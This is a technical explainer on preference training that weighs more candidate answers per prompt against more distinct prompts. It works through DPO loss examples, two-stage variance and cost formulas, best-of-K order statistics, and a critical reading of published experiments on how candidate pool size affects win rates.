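# More Samples per Prompt or More Prompts: Dividing the Compute of Preference Training

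## Prompts, candidates and the costs of preference training

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. It shifts the model towards answers that people, or an automatic substitute for people, judge to be better. The training data consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, at least two answers to it, and a judgement of which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual explanation of why comparisons work so well, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one.

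Language models write the answers, so a developer can sample as many per prompt as the budget allows. The same budget can buy many answers to few prompts or few answers to many prompts. Here, n is the number of distinct prompts and K is the candidate count, the number of answers sampled for each prompt (papers also use N, M or G for K). If K is the same for every prompt, the total is n × K answers, so raising K at a fixed total means lowering n.

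### One prompt through the pipeline

For example, given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and a K of 4, the policy writes four answers. The policy is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. A scorer then rates them, and may be a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which has learned from preference judgements to give any answer a number. In this example, the four scores are 7, 4, 8 and 5 out of ten.

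One use of these scores is to form a preference pair, with the 8 as the chosen answer and the 4 as the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on such pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

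Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, and 𝔼 the average over all pairs in the dataset. π_θ is the probability that the policy gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. So h(y) is positive for an answer that training has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The underlying theory measures this movement by KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

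At the start, the policy and the reference agree, so h is zero for both answers and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10. The quantity inside σ is then 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.12. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore has little further effect.

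Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses the scores more simply. The developer keeps the answer with the 8, discards the other three, and trains on the one kept as if it were an ordinary example answer. Picking the top-scoring answer of K is called best-of-K. An earlier version of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists the steps (choose prompts and a reward model, generate, select, fine-tune) and adds that the literature documents the details poorly, including which prompts to use.

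Online reinforcement learning keeps all four answers. Each answer is a rollout, sampled from the current policy, and the four together form a group. The group's average score, 6, is the baseline, so the answers count as +1, −2, +2 and −1. The update makes answers above the baseline more likely and answers below it less likely, and the next rollouts come from the updated policy. If all four answers had scored 6, every difference would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

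With one sample per prompt (K = 1), there is no pair, nothing to select from, and no baseline except the answer itself. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt because Rafailov and colleagues start from a formula in which an answer's reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt and takes a great deal of compute to estimate. The term cancels only when both answers belong to the same prompt, so an answer about the sky and an answer about tax law do not make a pair, however far apart their scores are.

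### Win rates, raw and length-controlled

Experiments on chat models mostly report a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer. A common test, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answers and is also the judge, giving for each instruction a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so a model tested against itself gets 50%.

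Judges strongly favor long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that one GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be as detailed as possible. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recompute the win rate with the length term set to zero. This estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long. After the correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also agreed better with human votes on the public site Chatbot Arena (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94).

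The choice between raw and length-controlled win rate can reverse a result. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduces a variant of DPO without a reference model, compares several methods of training the same Mistral model. One of them, CPO, had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% to 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled rate (23.8% to 26.8%). Any comparison of candidate counts or prompt counts could reverse in the same way if one arm of the experiment produces longer answers.

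### Twelve thousand answers, divided three ways

Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 answers. K answers to one prompt allow K(K−1)/2 different pairs, which gives the following.

| Prompts × answers each | Possible pairs per prompt | Possible pairs in all | Pairs if each prompt gives only its best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 × 2 | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 × 4 | 6 | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 × 12 | 66 | 66,000 | 1,000 |

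From the top row to the bottom, the developer gets eleven times as many possible pairs but loses five-sixths of the prompts. The figure of 66,000 pairs overstates the gain, though, because all 66 pairs for a prompt concern the same request and come from the same twelve answers. If a reward model has scored each answer once, eleven score differences determine the other 55. If the model overrates an answer, the error affects all eleven pairs that include it.

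The last column shows the opposite trend. Many recipes train on one pair per prompt, so a larger K gives them fewer training examples, each with a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Rejection sampling that keeps one answer per prompt loses examples in the same proportion. Three datasets that take the same compute to generate may therefore differ sixfold in the number of gradient steps per pass.

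### Four separate costs

The number of answers is only one way to state a budget. The developer pays for prompts, generating answers, labelling or scoring them, and gradient steps, and these costs vary separately.

Prompts can be almost free. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 of them from six public datasets. Good prompts in a demanding field are harder to get. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its open-weight models, lists a lack of prompts first among the obstacles to training mathematical reasoning, because valid questions become scarcer as they become harder. Lambert names writing prompts as one of the main uses of paid human effort today. In *LLM-jp-4* (2026), Liu, Kawahara and colleagues describe a Japanese project that wrote 2,243 school mathematics problems by hand, had a language model try to write a hundred variations on each,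 and kept about 150,000 after filtering. These prompts are cheap, but a variation with new names and numbers adds less than a new problem would.

Generation takes compute for each answer and a smaller amount for each prompt, because the model has to process the prompt and store the intermediate results in memory before it writes anything. Meta's engineers let all K answers to a prompt share these results, which, together with better memory management, more than doubled the throughput of their rejection sampling. Sharing saves the most compute when the context is long. In Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning data, the average example had 536 tokens (word fragments) of preceding conversation and 310 tokens of final answer. The twelfth answer to an old prompt therefore takes somewhat less compute than the first answer to a new one, so the case for large K is slightly stronger when the budget is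 measured in processor hours than when it is measured in answers.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) puts the price of a preference label at $0.0011 from GPT-4o and $0.67 from a human, taking the human figure from earlier work. If people judged every possible pair, labelling would cost about $4,000 for 6,000 prompts with 2 answers each, $12,000 for 3,000 prompts with 4, and $44,000 for 1,000 prompts with 12. A reward model that scores answers one at a time reads 12,000 answers in each case. Ranking, which OpenAI's labellers did for InstructGPT, falls between these extremes because one sitting with K answers settles all their pairs. Human data remains expensive in any form, and Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

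Gradient steps cost little in the experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues, who fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor rented at $1.75 an hour. That is $0.000175 per example (the paper prints $0.00001, an arithmetic error), or roughly a sixth of the price of a GPT-4o label. But they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, their answers were short, and they assumed that the prompts already existed. For LLM-jp-4, whose answers include long stretches of reasoning, Liu and colleagues padded every answer in the DPO stage to about 65,000 tokens. Two passes over 154,561 pairs then come to about 40 billion token positions, including padding, compared with 10.8 billion tokens in the supervised stage before it. A developer training on answers this long has good reason to count training pairs as well as labels.

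### What "more prompts" can mean

In the simplest sense, "more prompts" means more distinct prompts in the dataset, a larger n. It can also mean a larger P, the number of prompts per update, without adding any to the dataset. Or it can mean fewer passes over the same prompts, so that a larger share of the training steps uses prompts the policy has not yet seen.

LLM-jp-4 shows how P and n can change independently. Its smaller model trained on 154,561 pairs for two passes in batches of 256, or about 1,200 updates. Doubling the batch size would roughly double P, leave n unchanged and halve the number of updates. Doubling the dataset but making only one pass would double n and leave P and the number of updates unchanged. Doubling the dataset and keeping two passes would also double the training compute, so any improvement might come from the extra updates rather than the variety of the prompts.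 The same caution applies to the data experiments on the number of unique prompts for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Prompts counted as distinct in the preference stage may already have appeared in supervised training. Raghavendra and colleagues found in early experiments that performance suffered when the two stages shared prompts, so they kept the sets separate from then on. Lambert likewise warns of some overfitting when rejection sampling reuses every prompt from the supervised stage. Yet Liu and colleagues drew most of their DPO prompts from the supervised data, so they needed fewer new ones. They also allowed up to two pairs from one prompt when several answers tied for the lowest score. Their figure of 154,561 is therefore a count of pairs, and the number of distinct prompts, n, is smaller by an amount they do not report.

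### Candidate counts in published recipes

Most published datasets for DPO use between two and five answers per prompt. UltraFeedback, which many later studies reuse, has four. For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had GPT-4 score the four answers together. They mixed models to keep the answers dissimilar and to stop a style of writing from becoming a marker of quality, and they scored the answers jointly to make the scores more consistent. In describing the sampling, they do not explain why they chose four answers. Four answers allow six pairs, and the paper reports 340,025 pairs in all, but the widely used "binarized" version of the dataset keeps only one pair per prompt. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), that version pairs the top-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with a rejected answer picked at random from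 the other three, so half of the answers go unused. When the same study generates its own data on these prompts, it samples only two answers per prompt.

Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, ranked them with a small model called PairRM, and paired the highest with the lowest. They don't explain why they chose five. LLM-jp-4 follows the same pattern with four answers, again with no stated reason for the number. A language model scores the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and a prompt stays in the dataset only if its best answer scores above 6 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. The filters also remove pairs in which one answer is more than one and a half times as long as the other. Under such filters, K affects n directly, because a prompt whose four answers are all alike uses four generations and yields no pair.

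Llama 3's training used different numbers of candidate answers for the same prompts. Human annotators compared two answers, each from a different model. For rejection sampling, Meta's team sampled "typically between 10 and 30" answers to each of those prompts from the latest model and used the reward model to pick the best. The paper does not justify the range. The price of labels is a likely reason for the difference, since scoring thirty answers with a reward model costs far less than paying a person to compare two.

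In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) give reasons for both of their sample counts. They use five answers to build a preference pair and ten to estimate a prompt's difficulty, which they measure by the average reward of the ten. For the five, they cite earlier work, including SimPO, in which that many samples brought significant gains. This shows that five is enough for an improvement, but not whether three would have done as well or eight better. For the ten, they compared average rewards across the prompts of UltraFeedback and found that averages from ten samples had nearly the same distribution as averages from twenty, while rewards from single samples were less stable. They also cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05 as support, but a low p-value in that test is evidence that the two distributions differ.

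## How sampling error depends on prompts and candidates

Ten answers can give a good estimate of a model's average reward on one prompt, but they don't measure its reward on any other prompt. An estimate of the average reward over all the prompts users might send therefore has error from both the choice of prompts and the chance variation among answers to each prompt, and sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second.

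### The variance of a two-stage average

Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from a large population, samples K answers to each from a fixed policy, and averages the nK scores. The score of answer j to prompt i splits into three parts:

$$Z_{ij}=\mu+a_i+e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average over all prompts and answers, a_i is the gap between prompt i's average and μ, and e_ij is the gap between answer j's value and prompt i's average. V_prompt is the variance of a_i across prompts. V_answer is the variance of e_ij among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

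Averaging K answers to one prompt leaves a_i untouched, because all K answers share it, and divides the variance of the remaining part by K. The mean score for one prompt thus has variance V_prompt + V_answer/K. The prompts are independent, so averaging over n of them divides the whole sum by n:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{V_{\mathrm{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\mathrm{answer}}}{nK}$$

K appears only in the second term. Even with infinitely many answers to each prompt, an error of V_prompt/n remains.

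Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this formula to benchmark scores. In one example, answers are either right or wrong and the model's chance of success varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions, so V_prompt is 1/12 and V_answer is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions, with one answer each, cuts the variance by half and takes the same total number of answers as K = 2 on the original questions.

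If the total number of answers T = nK is fixed, then n = T/K and the variance becomes (K × V_prompt + V_answer)/T. Raising K increases the prompt part proportionally and leaves the answer part unchanged, so K = 1 gives the lowest variance whenever prompts differ at all. For the earlier budget of 12,000 answers, with V_prompt = 1 and V_answer = 4, the variance is 0.00042 with one answer to each of 12,000 prompts, 0.00067 with four answers to each of 3,000, and 0.00133 with twelve answers to each of 1,000.

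Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) reached the same result in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, while studying how to measure the distance between two language models. They compute the log-probability that each model gives to the same answers and average the squared differences. For similar models, this average approximates twice the KL divergence between them. The variance of the estimate has the same two terms, and they conclude that one answer per prompt is best if more independent prompts are freely available. Their map of 552 models uses 10,000 prompts with one answer each.

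They also describe a version of the estimate that subtracts each prompt's own average. It needs at least two answers per prompt, because a single answer gives no indication of how much the answers vary. Measuring V_prompt and V_answer separately has the same requirement, so even a developer who expects to settle on K = 1 needs a small pilot with K of 2 or more.

### Adding a price for each prompt

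Now let each new prompt cost c_p and each answer c_a, so that a budget B buys n = B/(c_p + K × c_a) prompts. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{B}\,(c_p+Kc_a)\left(V_{\mathrm{prompt}}+\frac{V_{\mathrm{answer}}}{K}\right)$$

When multiplied out, the product has four terms, and only two of them depend on K. One, c_a × V_prompt × K, grows with K because extra answers use up money for prompts. The other, c_p × V_answer/K, shrinks because each prompt, once paid for, yields more information. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

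$$K^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a}\cdot\frac{V_{\mathrm{answer}}}{V_{\mathrm{prompt}}}}$$

If the formula gives a value below 1, the best choice is K = 1. With V_prompt = 1, V_answer = 4, c_p = 4, c_a = 1 and a budget of 10,000, the formula gives K* = 4.

| K | Prompts | Answers | Variance from prompts | Variance from answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
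| 2 | 1,667 | 3,333 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 833 | 6,667 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 |
| 16 | 500 | 8,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

If prompts require no compute (c_p = 0), the same budget covers 10,000 answers, and K = 1 gives the lowest variance, 0.0005, compared with 0.0008 at K = 4.

The table is symmetric around the optimum, so half of K* and double K* give the same variance. Either one makes the standard error, the square root of the variance, only about 6% larger than it is at K*, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough.

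The cost of scoring an answer is part of c_a and can change K* a great deal. Suppose a person writes prompts at $1 each, and generating an answer and scoring it with a reward model costs one cent. If V_answer is four times V_prompt, K* is 20. If a person scores each answer instead, at the $0.67 that Raghavendra and colleagues quote for a human preference label, K* drops to about 2.4.

### The formula in survey sampling

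Survey statisticians solved this problem decades ago. National household surveys usually use two-stage cluster sampling, picking districts first and then households within them. A district corresponds to a prompt, and a household interview to an answer. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, take the variance and the optimal sample sizes from Cochran's 1977 textbook *Sampling Techniques*. The formula is still standard course material, for instance in the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025).

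In the eight countries that Aliaga and Ren examined, adding a district (listing its households and travelling there) cost 10 to 52 times as much as adding an interview. For a question about contraceptive use, the best number of interviews per district ranged from 13 to 47. The survey in Haiti did 33 interviews per district when 13 would have been best, but its standard error was only 11% above the minimum.

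Survey researchers express the variance ratio through the intracluster correlation ρ, which is roughly the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Here, ρ = V_prompt/(V_prompt + V_answer), and nK answers give the same sampling error as nK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) answers to separate prompts. In the table's example ρ is 0.2, so the 8,000 answers at K = 16 give the same sampling error as 2,000 answers to separate prompts. Aliaga and Ren found an average ρ of 0.06 across 48 surveys, much lower than the 1/3 in Miller's example. Because ρ is low and travel is expensive, survey researchers can reasonably conduct twenty interviews in one place.

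Prompts can form clusters too. The first term of the variance, V_prompt/n, assumes n independent prompts, but collections of prompts often contain groups of near-copies. In DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The questions therefore gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions would. The 150,000 mathematics prompts in LLM-jp-4, which include about 67 variations on each handwritten problem, are probably clustered in a similar way. If so, counting them as 150,000 independent prompts greatly overstates the precision, and a larger share of the budget should go to new problems.

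### Measured variances

V_answer is easy to measure for language models because, unlike with households, a researcher can ask the same question again and get a fresh answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured it for many pairs of models, using the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. The variation among answers usually contributed more to the error than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from answers, so V_answer was more than four times V_prompt. For two training runs from the same starting checkpoint, tested on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from answers was about six times that from questions, so V_answer was about 36 times V_prompt. At that ratio, K* is 6 even when a prompt takes no more compute than an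 answer.

These high ratios come from comparing two models. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the difficulty mostly cancels in the difference between their scores, and V_prompt is small. The difficulty does not cancel in a single model's average score, so the ratio can be much lower, as in Miller's example, where it is 2.

Miller and Wang both recommend averaging several answers per question on benchmarks, where the list of questions is fixed. When n cannot grow, raising K is the only option, and every extra answer reduces sampling error a little. This doesn't contradict the case for K = 1 in training, because a developer collecting training prompts can usually raise either n or K.

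### Generalisation bounds for RLHF

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the two-stage argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They estimate the policy's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each answer, the penalty is β times h(y), the log-ratio in the DPO loss. Because a few answers have extreme ratios, implementations often clip h(y) to between −τ and τ. If rewards are between 0 and 1, each answer's contribution then falls in an interval of width 1 + 2βτ.

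Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded terms is likely to be from its expected value. Tang and colleagues use it once for the nK answers, given the prompts, and once for the n prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error is at most

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{L}{nK}}\right),\qquad L=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{4}{\delta}$$

The first term again does not contain K. When every answer takes the same amount of compute and prompts take none, the bound is smallest at K = 1.

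They then add prices, with c_p as the compute for processing a new prompt (prefill), which all its answers share, and c_a as the compute for writing one answer (decoding). The bound is then smallest at

$$K^{*}=\max\left\{1,\left(\frac{c_p}{c_a}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

This two-thirds rule is cruder than the square-root rule because it uses only the range of possible scores, which is the same for prompts and for answers. At a cost ratio of 4, it gives a K of about 2.5 whatever the variances are. Tang and colleagues then replace the ranges with variances and arrive at the square-root formula, which at the same cost ratio gives a K of 4 if V_answer is four times V_prompt and 1 if it is a quarter of V_prompt. The square-root rule is the better guide when a developer has measured the variances. The two-thirds rule minimises an upper limit on the error, and the K that does this may not minimise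 the error itself.

Prefill alone is a weak reason for a large K. At Llama 3's average lengths (536 tokens of context, 310 of answer), the ratio of prompt compute to answer compute would be only 1.7 even if reading a token took as much compute as writing one. That ratio gives a K of 1.4 by the two-thirds rule and 2.6 by the square-root rule with a variance ratio of 4. Reading takes less compute than writing because the model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel. A large K requires expensive prompts, a very high variance ratio, or a purpose other than estimating an average.

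The full bound has two more terms, and neither shrinks as n or K grows. One is the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution, multiplied by a factor for how far the policy's prompts and answers have moved from that distribution. If the typical error is 0.1 and the factor is 2, this term adds 0.2 to the bound, however many prompts and answers are sampled. Better preference data may then help more than additional samples, though Tang and colleagues don't derive a formula for how much to collect.

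The other term is the distortion from clipping. A lower τ reduces the sampling error by narrowing the range of scores, but it changes the penalties of more answers. The bound is smallest when the share of clipped answers equals twice the sum of the two square roots. For 1,250 prompts with four answers each and δ = 0.05, that share is about 13%, and it falls as the sample grows.

### Averages and training signals

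The formula for the sampling error assumes that the developer fixed the policy before drawing the prompts, but training uses the data to choose the policy. For this case, Tang and colleagues give a second bound, which adds a penalty inside both square roots for how strongly the choice depends on the data. For picking the best of 20 checkpoints, with δ = 0.05, the penalty raises the sampling part by about 36%. Both square roots grow by the same factor, so the best K stays the same. For a whole training run, they can estimate the penalty only by assuming that training has settled near a stable optimum, and they state that they analyse the finished policy, not online reinforcement learning in progress.

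If the gradient in a single training step is a plain average over prompts and answers, its sampling variance still follows the simple formula, with the number of prompts per update, P, in place of n. But the next step starts from a changed policy, and a more precise gradient does not guarantee a better model.

Many preference methods don't take plain averages. DPO and best-of-K need at least two answers per prompt, so K = 1 doesn't work for them, even though it is the best value for an average when prompts themselves take no compute. In best-of-K, the expected score of the selected answer rises with K, so extra answers improve the training example as well as the precision of an estimate.

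Group baselines also make the signal depend on K. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, a prompt's rollouts contribute nothing when they all get the same reward. If the policy solves the prompt with probability p, this happens with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026). For a hard prompt with p = 0.1, that is 82% of the time at K = 2 and 43% at K = 8. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the variance of one prompt's gradient for a variant called Dr. GRPO and finds it proportional to (K − 1)/K², whereas the variance of a plain average is proportional to 1/K. At K = 1 the gradient's variance is zero because a single rollout is its own baseline, which makes its gradient always zero.

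## How a larger candidate pool changes preference pairs

If each prompt supplies one preference pair, raising K from 5 to 200 changes which answers go into the pairs but not the number of pairs. When the developer pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, a larger K makes the chosen answer better and the rejected one worse.

### The expected best and worst of K answers

If the scores of a policy's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution, the theory of order statistics, which deals with ranked samples, gives the expected score of the best of K answers in standard deviations (SD) above the prompt's mean. By symmetry, the expected score of the worst answer is equally far below the mean.

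| K | Expected best, in SD above the mean | Expected gap from best to worst, in SD | KL divergence of best-of-K, at most | Win rate of best-of-K over a single answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 0.81 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 2.93 | 98% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.49 | 4.30 | 99.5% |

The gains shrink quickly as the number of answers per prompt (K) grows. Going from 2 answers to 5 raises the expected best by 0.60 SD with three more answers, while going from 50 to 200 raises it by 0.50 SD with 150 more. Some of the rise is illusory, because selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. Adding prompts at the same K supplies more pairs of the same kind, about requests that are new to the policy, and leaves these figures unchanged.

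The KL column measures how far the distribution of best-of-K answers lies from the policy that wrote them. For any answer, let u be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. A single random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. For the best of K, the probability density at u is K × u^(K−1), which puts most of the weight near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and log u averages −1/K for the best of K answers, so

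$$\mathrm{KL}=\log K+(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}$$

At K = 5 this is 1.61 − 0.80 = 0.81, and at K = 200 it is 5.30 − 0.995 = 4.30.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, which fails when a policy can give the same answer twice. In their example, a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-K can at most make the better answer certain, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 4.30 at K = 200 and keeps growing with K. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2K(K − 1)δ, which is 0.08 for δ of one in a million and K = 200. The formula is therefore close for long, free-form answers but can be far too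 high for short ones.

The win rates in the last column, K/(K + 1), are upper bounds from the same paper. They apply when the judge uses the same reward that picked the answer, so a different judge will usually give a lower figure. Neither bound depends on the choice or number of prompts. Both describe best-of-K sampling, and a policy trained with DPO on best-of-K answers may move more or less than this, depending on β, the rejected answers and the number of gradient steps.

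### Pairing the best answer with the worst

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how increasing K affects DPO. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B base models, which they first fine-tuned on chat examples. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled K answers from the starting model, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. They trained for one pass over the pairs in batches of 128, so the prompt count n, the prompts per update P and the number of gradient steps were the same at every K. Only the compute used for generation and scoring grew.

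At small K, extra answers helped a great deal. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before DPO | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, after chat fine-tuning | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, after chat fine-tuning | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

The improvement stopped beyond K = 5. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 46.9 at K = 20, then dropped to 43.0 at K = 60 and 42.0 at K = 400. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose slightly before declining, and the two fine-tuned base models fluctuated or declined. The reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising, so the problem was probably the rejected answers.

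### Twenty-one ways to form a pair

To separate the two effects, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and selected those closest to seven points in the prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained separate models on each of the 21 possible pairings in which the chosen answer has the higher score, for a total of 84 models.

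The most reliable pairing took the chosen answer from two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer from two below. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, 3 points higher than pairing the best of five samples with the worst. Pairs with a small gap did poorly. The same model reached only 34.6% when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above. Still, all 84 models did at least as well as their starting checkpoints.

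They then repeated eleven of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The length-controlled win rates were as follows.

| Position of the rejected answer | Chosen answer: highest score | Chosen answer: mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Mean − 2 SD | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Mean − 1 SD | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Mean + 1 SD | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Mean + 2 SD | 28.4 | n/a |

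Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected answer should be two standard deviations below the mean, but the first column of results supports a looser rule. When the chosen answer is the best of 400, a rejected answer anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it gives nearly the same win rate. The win rate drops sharply only when the rejected answer is at the very bottom or above the mean.

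The reason the lowest-scoring answer does so much harm is less clear. If scores were normally distributed, the worst of 400 would lie about 3 standard deviations below the mean, only one further than the position that works best, yet using it reduced the win rate by 7 points. Real scores are often skewed, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so the lowest-scoring answer may be a rare failure, much worse than the policy's other answers. Making such failures even rarer would do little to correct the policy's ordinary mistakes. Xiao and colleagues did not inspect the lowest-scoring answers to test this explanation.

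In their final recipe, Xiao and colleagues use the best of all K samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer. With this recipe, win rates rose from K = 5 to K = 200 on all four models, though the gains diminished. The one small drop was between 100 and 200 samples on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a different reward model, Skywork, the win rate rose and then levelled off. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below, but that is well inside the range where the exact position hardly matters.

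### Does a large pool cause overfitting?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline of best-against-worst pairs to overfitting, based on the training loss. They compared six datasets that all used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. The dataset that used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one produced the lowest loss, but models trained on it did worse than models trained on pairs with a smaller score gap. The loss also fell towards a floor as K rose from 5 to 400, while the win rate peaked at K = 20. When the rejected answer was two standard deviations above the mean, the loss barely changed, which suggests that the model could not tell the two answers apart.

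A low training loss is weak evidence of overfitting, because widely separated pairs are easier to order whether or not the model overfits. The loss on held-out pairs would be a better test, but they do not report it. Training also used each pair only once, so the model had little chance to memorise it. More likely, the model learned crude features that separate an excellent answer from a broken one but do not help it tell a good answer from an excellent one.

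They also argue mathematically that the learning signal fades as K grows. For large K, the expected best score is roughly √(2 log K) standard deviations above the mean, and the expected worst is equally far below. They put the gap between the two inside the logistic function of the DPO loss. The approximation is rough, giving 3.26 at K = 200, where the exact value is 2.75. The larger problem is that the DPO loss contains the policy's own log-ratios, h(y), not the reward model's scores. Since h starts at zero, a pair from a pool of 400 begins with the same weight as a pair from a pool of five. The pair from the larger pool can lose weight sooner if the policy learns to separate its two answers faster, which would fit the loss curves.

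### What 400 samples per prompt buy

Xiao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 49.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using their method with 400 samples per prompt. This figure is the same as their result for a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean, so it may not come from the worst-of-five rule. They compare it with the 48.2 that Meng and colleagues reported for DPO with five samples. In that comparison, generating 80 times as many samples raised the win rate by 0.9 points. The raw win rate rose from 47.5 to 50.2, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, rose from 35.2 to 37.3.

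The comparison within the study is more favourable. The study's five-sample run scored only 45.2, so using 400 samples gained 3.9 points. Its 400-sample run that paired the best answer with the worst scored 42.0, so the choice of rejected answer made a 7-point difference with the same generation compute.

All of these results come from single training runs, and one comparison in the study suggests how much such runs vary. Pairs taken from two standard deviations above and below the mean should be much the same whether the pool has 200 answers or 400, yet the win rates were 48.2 and 50.7. If a difference of 2.5 points can arise by chance, the 0.9-point difference could be noise, and the 3.9-point difference is not much larger than noise.

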